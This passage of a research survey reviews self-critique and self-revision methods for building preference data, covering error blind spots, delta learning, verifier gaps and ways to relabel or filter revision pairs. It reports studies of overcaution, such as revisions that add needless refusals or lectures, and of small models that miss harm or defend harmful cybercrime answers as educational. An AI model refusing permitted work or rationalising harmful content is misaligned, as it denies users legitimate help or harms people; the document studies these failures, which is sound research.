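Whether a model notices an error also depends on where the error appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own unfinished answer or in a user's message. Tsui measured the model's "blind spot" as one minus the ratio of its correction rate for its own answers to its correction rate for users' messages. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. At that level, a model that corrects 80% of errors in users' messages corrects only about 28% of the same errors in its own answers. Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Asking for a critique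 may help in a similar way, since it also prompts the model to re-examine its answer, but Tsui did not test this.

The models often had the knowledge to correct the inserted errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A better prompt can therefore help a model catch more errors through self-critique, but the model may still miss many of the errors it makes naturally.

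### When two weak answers can still teach

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from revisions that are no better than its usual answers. They argue that in preference training, a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are weak.

In their main experiment, they used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. In every preference pair, the chosen answer came from a small Qwen 2.5 model and the rejected answer came from an even smaller one. For comparison, they used the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had scored answers from much stronger models.

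| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The 3B model scored 57.5 by itself, about the same as the larger model being trained, and the 1.5B model scored 45.8, so the larger model could not have learned much by imitating either. In an earlier test on other data from weak models, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it to prefer them over the rejected ones raised the average to 64.5.

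The two rows for Qwen 3B and 1.5B also compare automatic and judged labels on the same texts. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the automatic labels, and replacing them with its own judgements didn't improve results overall. In Huang and Goyal's similar test with Gemma and Mistral, judged labels mostly did better. Automatic labels probably do less harm when one source is clearly better than the other, but a developer can't assume that a model's second attempt is clearly better than its first.

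A simpler experiment shows that the objection to the ceiling argument depends on the two answers being different. Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers, which averaged 5.9 per answer before training. Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word made into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the average was 6.1, almost the same as before training.

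If the self-critique misses a violation, the violation stays in both the draft and the revision, so the model can't learn to avoid it from that pair. A partial repair can still be useful. If a draft recommends two illegal steps and the revision removes one, both answers are bad, but training still favours the one with fewer illegal steps. The model may even learn to avoid both steps, provided that it treats them as the same kind of fault.

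Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression. They represent each model by a direction and measure its quality by the cosine $\alpha$ of its angle to the ideal direction. Let $\alpha_0$ be the quality of the model in training, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the quality of the models that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training moves the model along the difference between the other two, and its quality rises if

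$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 N>0.$$

The first term is positive whenever the chosen source is better than the rejected one. $N$ measures how closely the rest of the difference lines up with the errors the model in training already makes. In many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so $N$ is usually small.

In self-revision, the two sources are the same model with and without a critique, so their errors are related. Errors that the draft and revision share are harmless because they cancel out. But if the revision exaggerates one of the model's existing faults, such as a habit of lecturing, $N$ can be large enough to make the model worse. The theorem concerns a much simpler model than a language model, so it is only a guide to where the risk lies.

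In practice, training can also fail to improve a model even when the preferred answer is better than the rejected one. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen's 72B model with answers from its 32B or 14B model, training on the pairs lowered the average score. Both answers were much better than what the trained model could write, and both became less likely during training. The same could happen when a weaker model is trained on very good drafts corrected by a very good reviser.

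### What the critique itself adds

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, writing a critique before revising clearly helped only the small models, although the large models' revisions also scored slightly higher with one. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often "inaccurate or overstated", yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. On the face of it, this suggests that describing a violation correctly may not matter much.

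This may be because the request for a revision already tells the model to remove anything harmful, unethical or illegal. A large model that skips the critique still has to notice the violation, but it can do so while it rewrites. Most of the drafts also had an obvious fault with a simple fix, which was to decline. The landlord's question is harder, because a good revision has to replace one step and keep the other.

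A harmlessness score can't show whether a mistaken critique led the model to delete sound advice. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques for their main results, partly because critiques make the model's reasoning visible and might help the model find subtler harms.

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) reports failures at two of the three steps. Chacón Menke and Phan tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using versions that other developers had modified to remove the tendency to refuse. Each model answered 90 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, 15 from each of six categories, then criticised and revised its answers. A classifier judged whether the drafts and revisions were harmful.

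All four models produced fewer harmful answers after revision, and most cut the rate by more than half. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons in writing before it answers, improved most. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B performed similarly to each other, though Gemma had more trouble with illegal activities. Qwen2.5-7B improved only a little, often found nothing wrong with harmful answers, and occasionally made them worse.

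When revision failed, the models had usually either overlooked the harm when critiquing their answers or added a warning but kept the harmful content. On requests about cybercrime, they often defended their answers as educational.

The experiment did not train any models on the revisions, and its results may not carry over to ordinary models. Chacón Menke and Phan suggest that removing the tendency to refuse may have damaged Qwen's ability to recognise harm. Their revision prompt told the models to refuse if the question itself was harmful, so a model could produce a safe revision after a useless critique. Asking the models to recommend refusal only "if necessary" was crucial to stopping them from criticising harmless answers.

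### From "cannot self-correct" to "it depends on the task"

Several studies in 2023 cast doubt on whether language models could improve their answers without outside help. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* found that most models struggled to criticise answers, especially their own. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

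Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tasks. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the experiments' use of the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which meant that a model never revised an answer that was already right. GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5% under this rule, but someone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model to revise.

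Huang and colleagues also found that revision had a hidden advantage in a constrained writing task, because the feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt did. Revision appeared to raise the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

This helps reconcile their results with the success of Constitutional AI, where the model is first instructed to be harmless when it is asked to revise its answer. Much of the improvement may come from this new instruction rather than from skill at self-criticism. A developer could test this by showing the model the principle before it answers and comparing that answer with the revision.

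Newer models do better, but mainly on answers they can check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem that is hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. The other two tasks in the table are the multiple-choice parts of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after revision.

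| Model | Logical formulas | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on the first two tasks, 2.5 on the last) | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

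No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from correct to wrong on the logical formulas, but the figure reached 13.25% on the other question sets. Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it was to check the answers to each BBEH subtask. Revision tended to help more on subtasks rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

Principles also differ in how easily a model can check them. A model can check whether an answer mentions a forbidden topic, so self-critique should work well for the kind of rule used in Direct Principle Feedback. Whether an answer is condescending or subtly misleading is harder to check, so a critique has less evidence to draw on. Self-critique can also make answers worse. In a word-clue game from the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Because the game has no single right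 answer, it resembles most constitutional revision more closely than a logical formula does.

### The gap between generating and verifying

The hope behind self-improvement is that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurable quantity, the *generation-verification gap*. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from model $f$. Let $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ be the same model after reweighting its answers by the scores of a verifier $g$, for example by discarding those with low scores. The gap is

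$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w(\hat u_g)])-J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and as its own verifier it accepts 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. About 73% of the accepted answers are then correct, so the gap is 13 points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero. The *relative gap* divides the gap by the room for improvement, so here it is 13/40, or about 32%. Song and colleagues calculate it for each prompt and average the results.

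In the experiments, base models from several families each generated 128 answers per question and checked their own answers. On maths problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less under nearly every checking method. With the more stable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

The gap also depended on the task. On factual questions, it stayed below one point for every size of Qwen-2, although the 72B model answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against. On small sudoku puzzles, only models with about 70 billion parameters gained anything. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and keeping only the answers it judged correct raised this by 17 points.

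Revision pairs with automatic labels involve no such filtering, so the gap does not directly predict what a model learns from them. The gap measures how well a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, which is close to noticing flaws in an answer. A model with no gap on some kind of question has little basis for a useful critique there, even if it can rewrite text well.

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of self-improvement, and larger models did not take noticeably longer to reach that point. Repeating the process with the same model will therefore probably add little after the first few rounds. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's. A stronger critic can therefore raise the limit on what the data can teach, although the method is then no longer self-revision.

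### Whether models resist corrections to their own drafts

A model might also recognise a good correction but reject it because it favours its own writing. Language models acting as judges often prefer their own answers. In experiments by Song and colleagues, every model gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and, for each draft, found one small edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected it, but in a new conversation. Neither model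 was told that the program had approved the edit.

The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, compared with 20.4% for the other models. This difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no evidence that models reject good edits more often when the draft is their own. In 38 of the 39 cases where a model rejected an edit to its own draft, it cited a flaw in the edit as its reason, such as a new word that spoiled a limerick's rhyme.

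The comparison is imperfect because the other models varied widely in strictness, rejecting between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits. Guey and Bougault also used mid-tier models and simple instructions, and they warn that the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 points. Self-preference may still matter for principles about tone or fairness, where no program can check whether an edit is an improvement.

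At least for checkable instructions, models that revise their own answers seem weakest at finding the correction. The models in this test received the fix, while a constitutional reviser has to notice the fault and write the fix itself.

### Whether self-improvement needs a certain model size

The Llama 3-8B replication tested only one model size, so it can't show whether self-improvement requires a minimum size, or what that minimum would be. Some researchers have concluded that self-improvement works only above a certain size, and Zhang calls it "an emergent property" because of the endless farewells in that replication.

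*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes revision as "lossy" below a threshold of typically about 50 billion parameters, but gives no data or source for this figure. It may reflect the 52-billion-parameter model used in the original Constitutional AI experiments. Those experiments showed that the method worked at that size but did not establish that it fails in smaller models, and critiques helped the smaller models more than the larger ones.

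Other evidence supports a gradual effect of scale. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that larger models criticised their own summaries better, even though those summaries were harder to fault, but cautions that there is no strong reason to consider this a fundamental trend. Bai and colleagues likewise found that larger models were better at identifying harm in 438 comparisons between answers.

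Stronger models aren't always better at correcting themselves, though. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the strongest of the three models, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected the smallest share of its errors, only 16.7%. The few errors that a strong model makes are probably the ones it finds hardest to recognise.

The results on the generation-verification gap are evidence against any single size threshold. A gap appeared at about 70 billion parameters for sudoku, at a much smaller size for school maths, and at no size for factual questions. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of ability. With almost every checking method, Llama-2 7B had no gap on maths problems, while Qwen-2 7B, a newer model of about the same size, had a positive gap.

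Small models can also learn to judge answers if their training data contains outside information. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed a small model the correct solutions to maths problems while it critiqued other solutions, and kept only the critiques that reached the right verdict. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on these critiques, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The trained models did not see the correct solutions at test time.

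The researchers used these critics to choose among 16 answers to each problem. With the 1.5-billion-parameter models, choosing the most common answer gave 55.7% accuracy, and weighting the vote by the critic's verdicts gave 58.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter models, the weighting raised accuracy from 61.8% to 63.0%. Fine-tuning on the critiques alone did not help the smaller critic, which reached only 55.5% before reinforcement learning.

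A critic with 1.5 billion parameters can be useful, even though that is far below the 50 billion supposedly needed. But its training depended on knowing which solutions were correct. A constitution describes what a good answer should be like but doesn't supply one, and an automatic label doesn't show whether the critique was right.

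## Checking the labels and repairing the data

Developers make most repairs to revision pairs before training, while they still have each draft, critique and revision together. The most direct repair is to compare the two answers and replace the automatic label with a judgment of which is better.

### Judging after revising

In Refine-n-Judge, Cayir and colleagues used one model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, to both refine and judge answers. The model writes feedback on an answer, rewrites it, and then scores the old and new versions on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the new version is better, it becomes the draft for the next round. The process stops when the new version is worse or about as good, or after ten rounds.

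The researchers do not report how often the judge rejected a revision, but the rate can be roughly estimated because every chain that stops before the tenth round ends with a rejection. Most of the 78,000 prompts had only one or two refinements. If that count includes only accepted refinements, the judge rejected between a third and a half of all revisions in those chains.

Many of the rejected revisions were probably as good as the version before them. Cayir and colleagues showed the judge each pair ten more times in random order. It always preferred the first accepted revision to the original answer, but its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within four refinements. It chose almost at random between the last accepted answer and the rejected one.

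Llama 3.1-8B scored 7.5 on MT-Bench after fine-tuning on the final answers and 6.9 after fine-tuning on the original ones. For Llama 3.3-70B, the scores were 8.6 and 8.4. The models were trained only to imitate the answers, so these results do not show how the judged pairs would work under DPO.

Other recipes apply a similar check. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a model revise a solution for up to five rounds and keeps the result only if it scores higher than the original. The check is especially useful there because the prompt describes the model's solution as one that "contains errors or is incomplete", and such a claim can make a model abandon a correct answer. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, requests a rewrite only for answers that have failed a judge's test. The judge's note on the weakest aspect serves as the critique, and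 the rewrite must pass the same test. This leaves good drafts unchanged, but a rewrite aimed at one judge's criticism may improve that judge's verdict more than it helps a user.

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) repeats the check during training. The model writes a new answer to each prompt, and if a reward model scores it above the chosen answer, the method drops the pair. The paper argues that marking a poor answer as chosen does more harm than marking a good one as rejected, so in revision pairs, a bad revision would be a bigger problem than a good draft.

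A developer can use a judge's verdicts to relabel pairs or to remove them. Suppose that the revision is better in a share $b$ of pairs, and that the judge is right with probability $a$ whichever answer is better. Relabelling makes a share $a$ of the labels correct. If the developer instead removes every pair in which the judge prefers the draft, the share of correct labels among the rest is

$$\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

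The table uses a hypothetical judge with 85% accuracy. The two values of $b$ come from the earlier counts of corrected and overturned answers for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths and Llama-3.1-70B on questions about a passage.

| Method | Correct labels if $b$ = 90% | Correct labels if $b$ = 43% |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic label | 90% | 43% |
| Judge relabels every pair | 85% | 85% |
| Judge removes pairs where it prefers the draft | 98% (78% of pairs kept) | 81% (45% of pairs kept) |

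If most revisions are improvements, using a mediocre judge to relabel pairs makes the labels less accurate, while using it to remove pairs makes them more accurate. In this model, removal gives more accurate labels whenever $b$ is above one half.

However, removing mislabelled pairs does not correct the bias towards the revisions' style. The revision is still the chosen answer in every remaining pair, so a marker such as a closing line that appears in every revision still predicts the label perfectly. In the earlier worked example, removing pairs with a perfect judge would leave the marker's first gradient at 0.50, while relabelling them lowered it to 0.41. Only pairs in which the draft wins provide evidence against the marker, and removal discards them.

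### Data on good and bad edits

A judge can also learn from examples of good and bad editing. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected such examples at NVIDIA with more than 7,000 annotators for *HelpSteer3*. Three to five people wrote feedback on each answer, and others edited the answer to follow it. The researchers excluded answers from editing if most annotators had rated them perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, or not helpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch. Constitutional recipes usually skip this filtering and revise every draft.

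Part of the dataset pairs a good edit with a worse alternative for each of 3,274 answers. Some alternatives are edits in which the annotator ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good edits lengthened them by 33. The researchers suggest that annotators found deleting text easier than writing it.

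A revision can also be an unchanged copy of the original answer. The human editors did not submit any, but a Llama 3.3 70B model fine-tuned on their edits left about 30% of answers untouched, even when given feedback on clear faults. Human editors keep most of an answer's opening words, so a model that copies the answer predicts most of the target correctly. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the good and bad edits and used it for reinforcement learning. The copying then stopped, and the average answer grew from 2,284 to 2,614 characters.

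This reward model would need more data before it could judge constitutional revisions. Half of its training pairs rank an edited answer above an unchanged one, which was reasonable because the editors worked only on answers with known faults. But the data contain no case in which leaving the answer alone was right, so the reward model might favour edited answers, as the automatic label does. Pairs that rank a good draft above a needless edit would supply the missing cases. The researchers also filtered out unsafe prompts, so the data are of little use for judging refusals.

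The project also offers some evidence on weak critiques. When Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B wrote its own feedback and edits, its answers grew from about 2,200 to 3,587 characters, and its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, went from 85.0 to 84.6. With separately trained feedback and editing models, the score was 87.0 and the answers averaged 2,614 characters. The margins of error are about ±1.5 points, so the gain in score is uncertain, but the trained models clearly added less text.

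### Cleaning the text

Some faults are simple enough to remove without judging the answers. The Llama 3-8B replication of Constitutional AI produced a model that kept saying goodbye. In a 2026 student project at Stanford, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang cleaned the revisions and trained again.

GPT-4o-mini cleaned about 22,000 responses. It was instructed to keep only one copy of each repeated sentence or sign-off, remove emojis and stray foreign characters, delete sentences cut off at the end, and then repair the punctuation. It was not allowed to add facts or warnings, or to make refusals weaker or stronger. It had to return responses that were already clean unchanged.

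Zhang cleaned the data before fine-tuning on the revisions. The fine-tuned model could still produce some repetition, so Zhang also cleaned both of its answers in each pair before GPT-4o chose between them. Cleaning only one answer would create a new difference for the model to learn.

During fine-tuning on the cleaned data, the loss fell from 2.06 to 1.73. During DPO, the model came to give the chosen answer the higher implicit reward in 68% of pairs, and its predictions became only slightly less varied. Zhang concludes that cleaning made the pipeline stable and free of collapse.

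The curves are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model's loss can fall smoothly while it learns to loop. The earlier failure showed up in the answers the model wrote, and Zhang has not yet reported results on new prompts. The project includes code to measure how often answers end by repeating themselves, along with tests of helpfulness and safety. Running these on models trained with and without cleaning would settle the question.

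Cleaning can remove only the artifacts that someone has listed, so others can remain even if the loops are gone. Zhang's rule about refusals also leaves needless refusals in the data. The rule is still sensible, because a cleaner that changed refusals into answers could make the safety labels wrong.

### Testing what caused the preference

A revision can be better than its draft for reasons unrelated to the principle. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, try to detect this with two judges. One scores how well an answer meets a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and the other scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. Each judge scores every answer three times on a scale from 1 to 10, and the median counts.

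The method uses unrevised answers. A model writes requests for which the criterion might matter, and several models write 20 answers to each. The researchers then check whether answers that meet the criterion score higher than those that don't, using scores from the judge that has not seen the criterion. They divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the spread within the groups, and keep requests where the result is between 0.5 and 2. A lower value suggests that the criterion is irrelevant to the request, as a rule about citing legal sources would be to a request for a poem. A higher value suggests that the difference is too obvious to be of much use in training. The same test could catch mismatches between requests and principles in recipes that choose a principle at random.

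For each remaining pair, let $\Delta_A$ be the chosen answer's lead on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ its lead in overall quality. The *attribution ratio* is

$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}.$$

A pair is kept only if both leads are positive and the ratio $\Delta_A/\Delta_B$ is at least 0.6. Suppose the principle is "remove illegal advice" and a draft contains one legally doubtful sentence. The judge given the principle scores the draft 6 and the revision 8. The revision is also better organised, and the other judge scores the draft 4 and the revision 8. Then $\Delta_A=2$, $\Delta_B=4$ and the ratio is 0.5, so the pair is discarded because much of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the principle. If the other judge had scored the draft 6, both leads would be 2, the ratio would be 1, and the pair would be kept.

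The researchers rank the surviving pairs by $\mathrm{AR}\times\Delta_B$. This product equals the smaller of the two leads, so a pair ranks highly only if the chosen answer is clearly better on both scores.

The next table shows the effect on Qwen3-8B, using a benchmark of instruction following (IFBench) and one of Chinese legal practice (PLawBench).

| How the training pairs were selected | IFBench | PLawBench |
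|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.67 | 41.29 |
| Random pairs | 29.67 | 33.39 |
| Overall-quality judge only | 31.67 | 42.49 |
| Criterion judge only | 31.00 | 44.10 |
| Full method | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| Full method without the final ranking | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| Also without the attribution ratio | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| Also without the test of requests | 28.67 | 46.21 |

The two judges together did better than either alone, and each part of the method seems to help. But every result comes from a single training run, and on IFBench the most reduced version scored a point below random pairs, so small differences are weak evidence. Training on 20,000 pairs from the full method scored 35.00 on IFBench, compared with 32.33 for training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3.

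For revision pairs, requiring both leads to be positive may be more useful than the ratio. If a revision replaces a good answer about Python processes with a refusal, the overall-quality judge should score it lower, and the pair is discarded. The ratio is less sensitive because the method discards pairs with $\Delta_B$ above 5, and $3/5$ is 0.6, so any pair with $\Delta_A$ of at least 3 passes. A revision that removes a blatant violation but adds a lecture would pass if the second judge doesn't penalize the lecture.

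Cost is another limit. The medical version needed about 5.4 million judgements to produce roughly 2,000 pairs, at an estimated total cost of $1,600 to $1,900. Scoring an existing revision pair would cost much less because it would need only 12 judgements.

### Putting both answers through the rewriter

The attribution ratio is meant to find pairs with irrelevant differences. Borrowing the double rewrite that *RATE* uses to test reward models may avoid creating many of those differences.

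One of the paper's tests shows why this works. The researchers added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that the reward model gives lower rewards to reviews that begin with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference.

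The same procedure could produce revision pairs. This is a proposal, since no published experiment appears to have trained on such pairs. A developer would revise the draft to follow the principle, then have the same model rewrite the revision to break the principle again and change nothing else. The first rewrite would be the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. For the landlord's question, the three texts might be:

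| Text | Answer |
|---|---|
| Draft, not used in the pair | "Send a written notice about the arrears. If they ignore it, change the locks while they are at work." |
| Revision, chosen | "I'm sorry, that sounds stressful. Send a written notice about the arrears. If they ignore it, apply to a court for an eviction order." |
| Revision rewritten to break the principle, rejected | "I'm sorry, that sounds stressful. Send a written notice about the arrears. If they ignore it, change the locks while they are out." |

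Both answers open with the same sympathy and first differ at the illegal advice, so the opening has no effect on training. Accidental deletions would do less harm for the same reason. If the revision had dropped the written notice, the second rewrite would probably lack it too, so the model would not learn to prefer answers without it.

*RATE* assumes that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions, which may not hold for safety principles. A cautious model might refuse to put illegal advice back, or might add a warning when it does, and the warning would then count as a feature of rejected answers. A model trained only to be helpful, like the one that wrote the original Constitutional AI drafts, would be a better choice for this step. The rejected answers would also be less typical of what the trained model writes, and so less useful for correcting its usual behaviour.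 Because the two answers would be so similar, an anchored loss might be safer than plain DPO.

Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews with GPT-4o cost the researchers only about $60, though chatbot answers are often longer and so could cost more to rewrite.

### Training on ties

A developer can supplement existing ordinary revision pairs with *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features. Labelling a tie by coin toss is equivalent to setting its target probability to one half, so by the earlier formula the slope of the loss is $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12$, where $m$ is the model's lead for one answer over the other. If the model has no preference, the slope is zero and the tie doesn't change the model. The slope is 0.05 at a lead of 0.2 and 0.38 at a lead of 2.

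Selective Tie Learning uses this fact to choose ties. Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs and measure its lead on each candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest leads in either direction, then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and these ties. The selection needs no human labels or knowledge of which features are misleading, but the method takes two training runs.

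The researchers also tested the method on hotel recommendations. A hotel's quality depended mainly on its price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, usually matched quality in the training data but did not affect it. To make a tie, the researchers copied a hotel's profile and changed only those seven details. They then tested Llama-3.2-1B on hotels for which the irrelevant details usually pointed to the worse choice. The model chose correctly 74.6% of the time with 500 randomly selected ties and 92.1% of the time with 500 ties selected by lead.

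Adding ties slightly lowers accuracy when the irrelevant features do predict the label. In a simpler model with artificial data, adding all available ties lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% on data like the training set.

Moya and colleagues leave open the harder problem of finding ties among real answers. Self-revision is one possible source. If a draft already follows the principle and its revision is no better or worse, any consistent difference between them is a revision artifact. Labelling such pairs by coin toss would directly counter the effect of the artifacts in the other pairs. The last two answers in a Refine-n-Judge chain are also natural candidates, because the judge chose between them almost at random. No experiment appears to have tried either source.

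If the judge mistakenly declared a tie because it overlooked a fault that the revision had fixed, labelling the pair by coin toss would teach the model that the fault doesn't matter. Ties also have a related limit, acknowledged in a reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the original method. Ties chosen with a careful but imperfect measure of quality cannot correct that measure's errors, although they can still reduce a model's reliance on cruder signals.

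### The objection that judges are biased

Nearly all of these remedies need a judge, and language models have known biases as judges. They can favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it. Using such a model instead of the automatic label may only replace one bias with another.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because a developer can swap the order of the two answers, as Cayir and colleagues did. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers shaped by its own preferences, is harder. When they asked four models to compare Llama 3.1-8B trained on refined data with the same model trained on the original data, GPT-4 preferred the refined-data version in 61.6% of cases, Claude in 62.1% and Gemini in 64.2%. Llama 3.3-70B, which they name as refiner and judge, preferred it in 69.3%. The higher figure is consistent with self-preference but does not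 prove it.

Shared blind spots are a more serious problem for self-revision. A model that overlooks the illegal lockout in its critique will probably overlook it as a judge too. The calculation for removing pairs assumed that the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the reviser's, so it is too optimistic when the same model revises and judges. A judge from another model family should help. Wang, Lu and colleagues used one model for both of their judges, but they also rescored 50 pairs with three other models in place of the overall-quality judge. The rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.84. This suggests that the choice of model made little difference, but all four could still share a bias.

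Written principles also leave out part of what people prefer. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models that predicted human preferences from written criteria with models that also learned directly from the texts. They estimate that written criteria can capture at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Giving more weight to the written criteria also lost more of the preference that the criteria don't capture. These are judgements of creative and professional work, so the figures may not apply to safety. But tone and condescension are also hard to define in writing, and a judge who checks only the principle could miss them.

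The automatic label is itself biased, since it always marks the revision as better. A biased judge can still improve on it, and a developer can measure the judge's biases in advance. One simple test is to show the judge good drafts alongside reworded copies with the same meaning. If it prefers the copies 70% of the time, it is favouring the rewording itself. *RATE* can then help to identify which attribute is responsible. Soft labels also limit the harm from a biased judgement.

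### Which remedy helps with which problem

No experiment has compared these remedies on the same revision pairs, so the entries in the table below are judgements based on the evidence above and on how each method works. Two of the remedies in the table, checking the principle with a program and adding safe requests with helpful answers, come from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Style of revisions | Degenerate edits | Over-refusal | Weak critique |
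|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge removes pairs where the revision is no better | Little help | Strong help | Helps if the judge values helpfulness | Removes useless pairs but does not recover missed violations |
| Judge relabels pairs | Some help | Strong help if the judge is accurate | Helps if the judge values helpfulness | Little help |
| Training on good and bad edits | Unclear, and may add length | Helps, but needs examples where no edit is best | Untested | Helps if people also write the feedback |
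| Cleaning the text | Removes listed artifacts only | Removes loops and fragments | No help, by design | No help |
| Two judges and an attribution ratio | Some help | Strong help | Helps through the overall-quality score | Removes useless pairs |
| Rewriting both answers (proposal) | Potentially strong help | May reduce harm from deletions | No help | No help |
| Ties | Strong help if the ties are reliable | Little help | Little help | No help |
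| Checking the principle with a program | No help | Catches failed repairs | No help | Strong help, for checkable principles only |
| Safe requests with helpful answers chosen | Little help | Little help | Strong help | No help |
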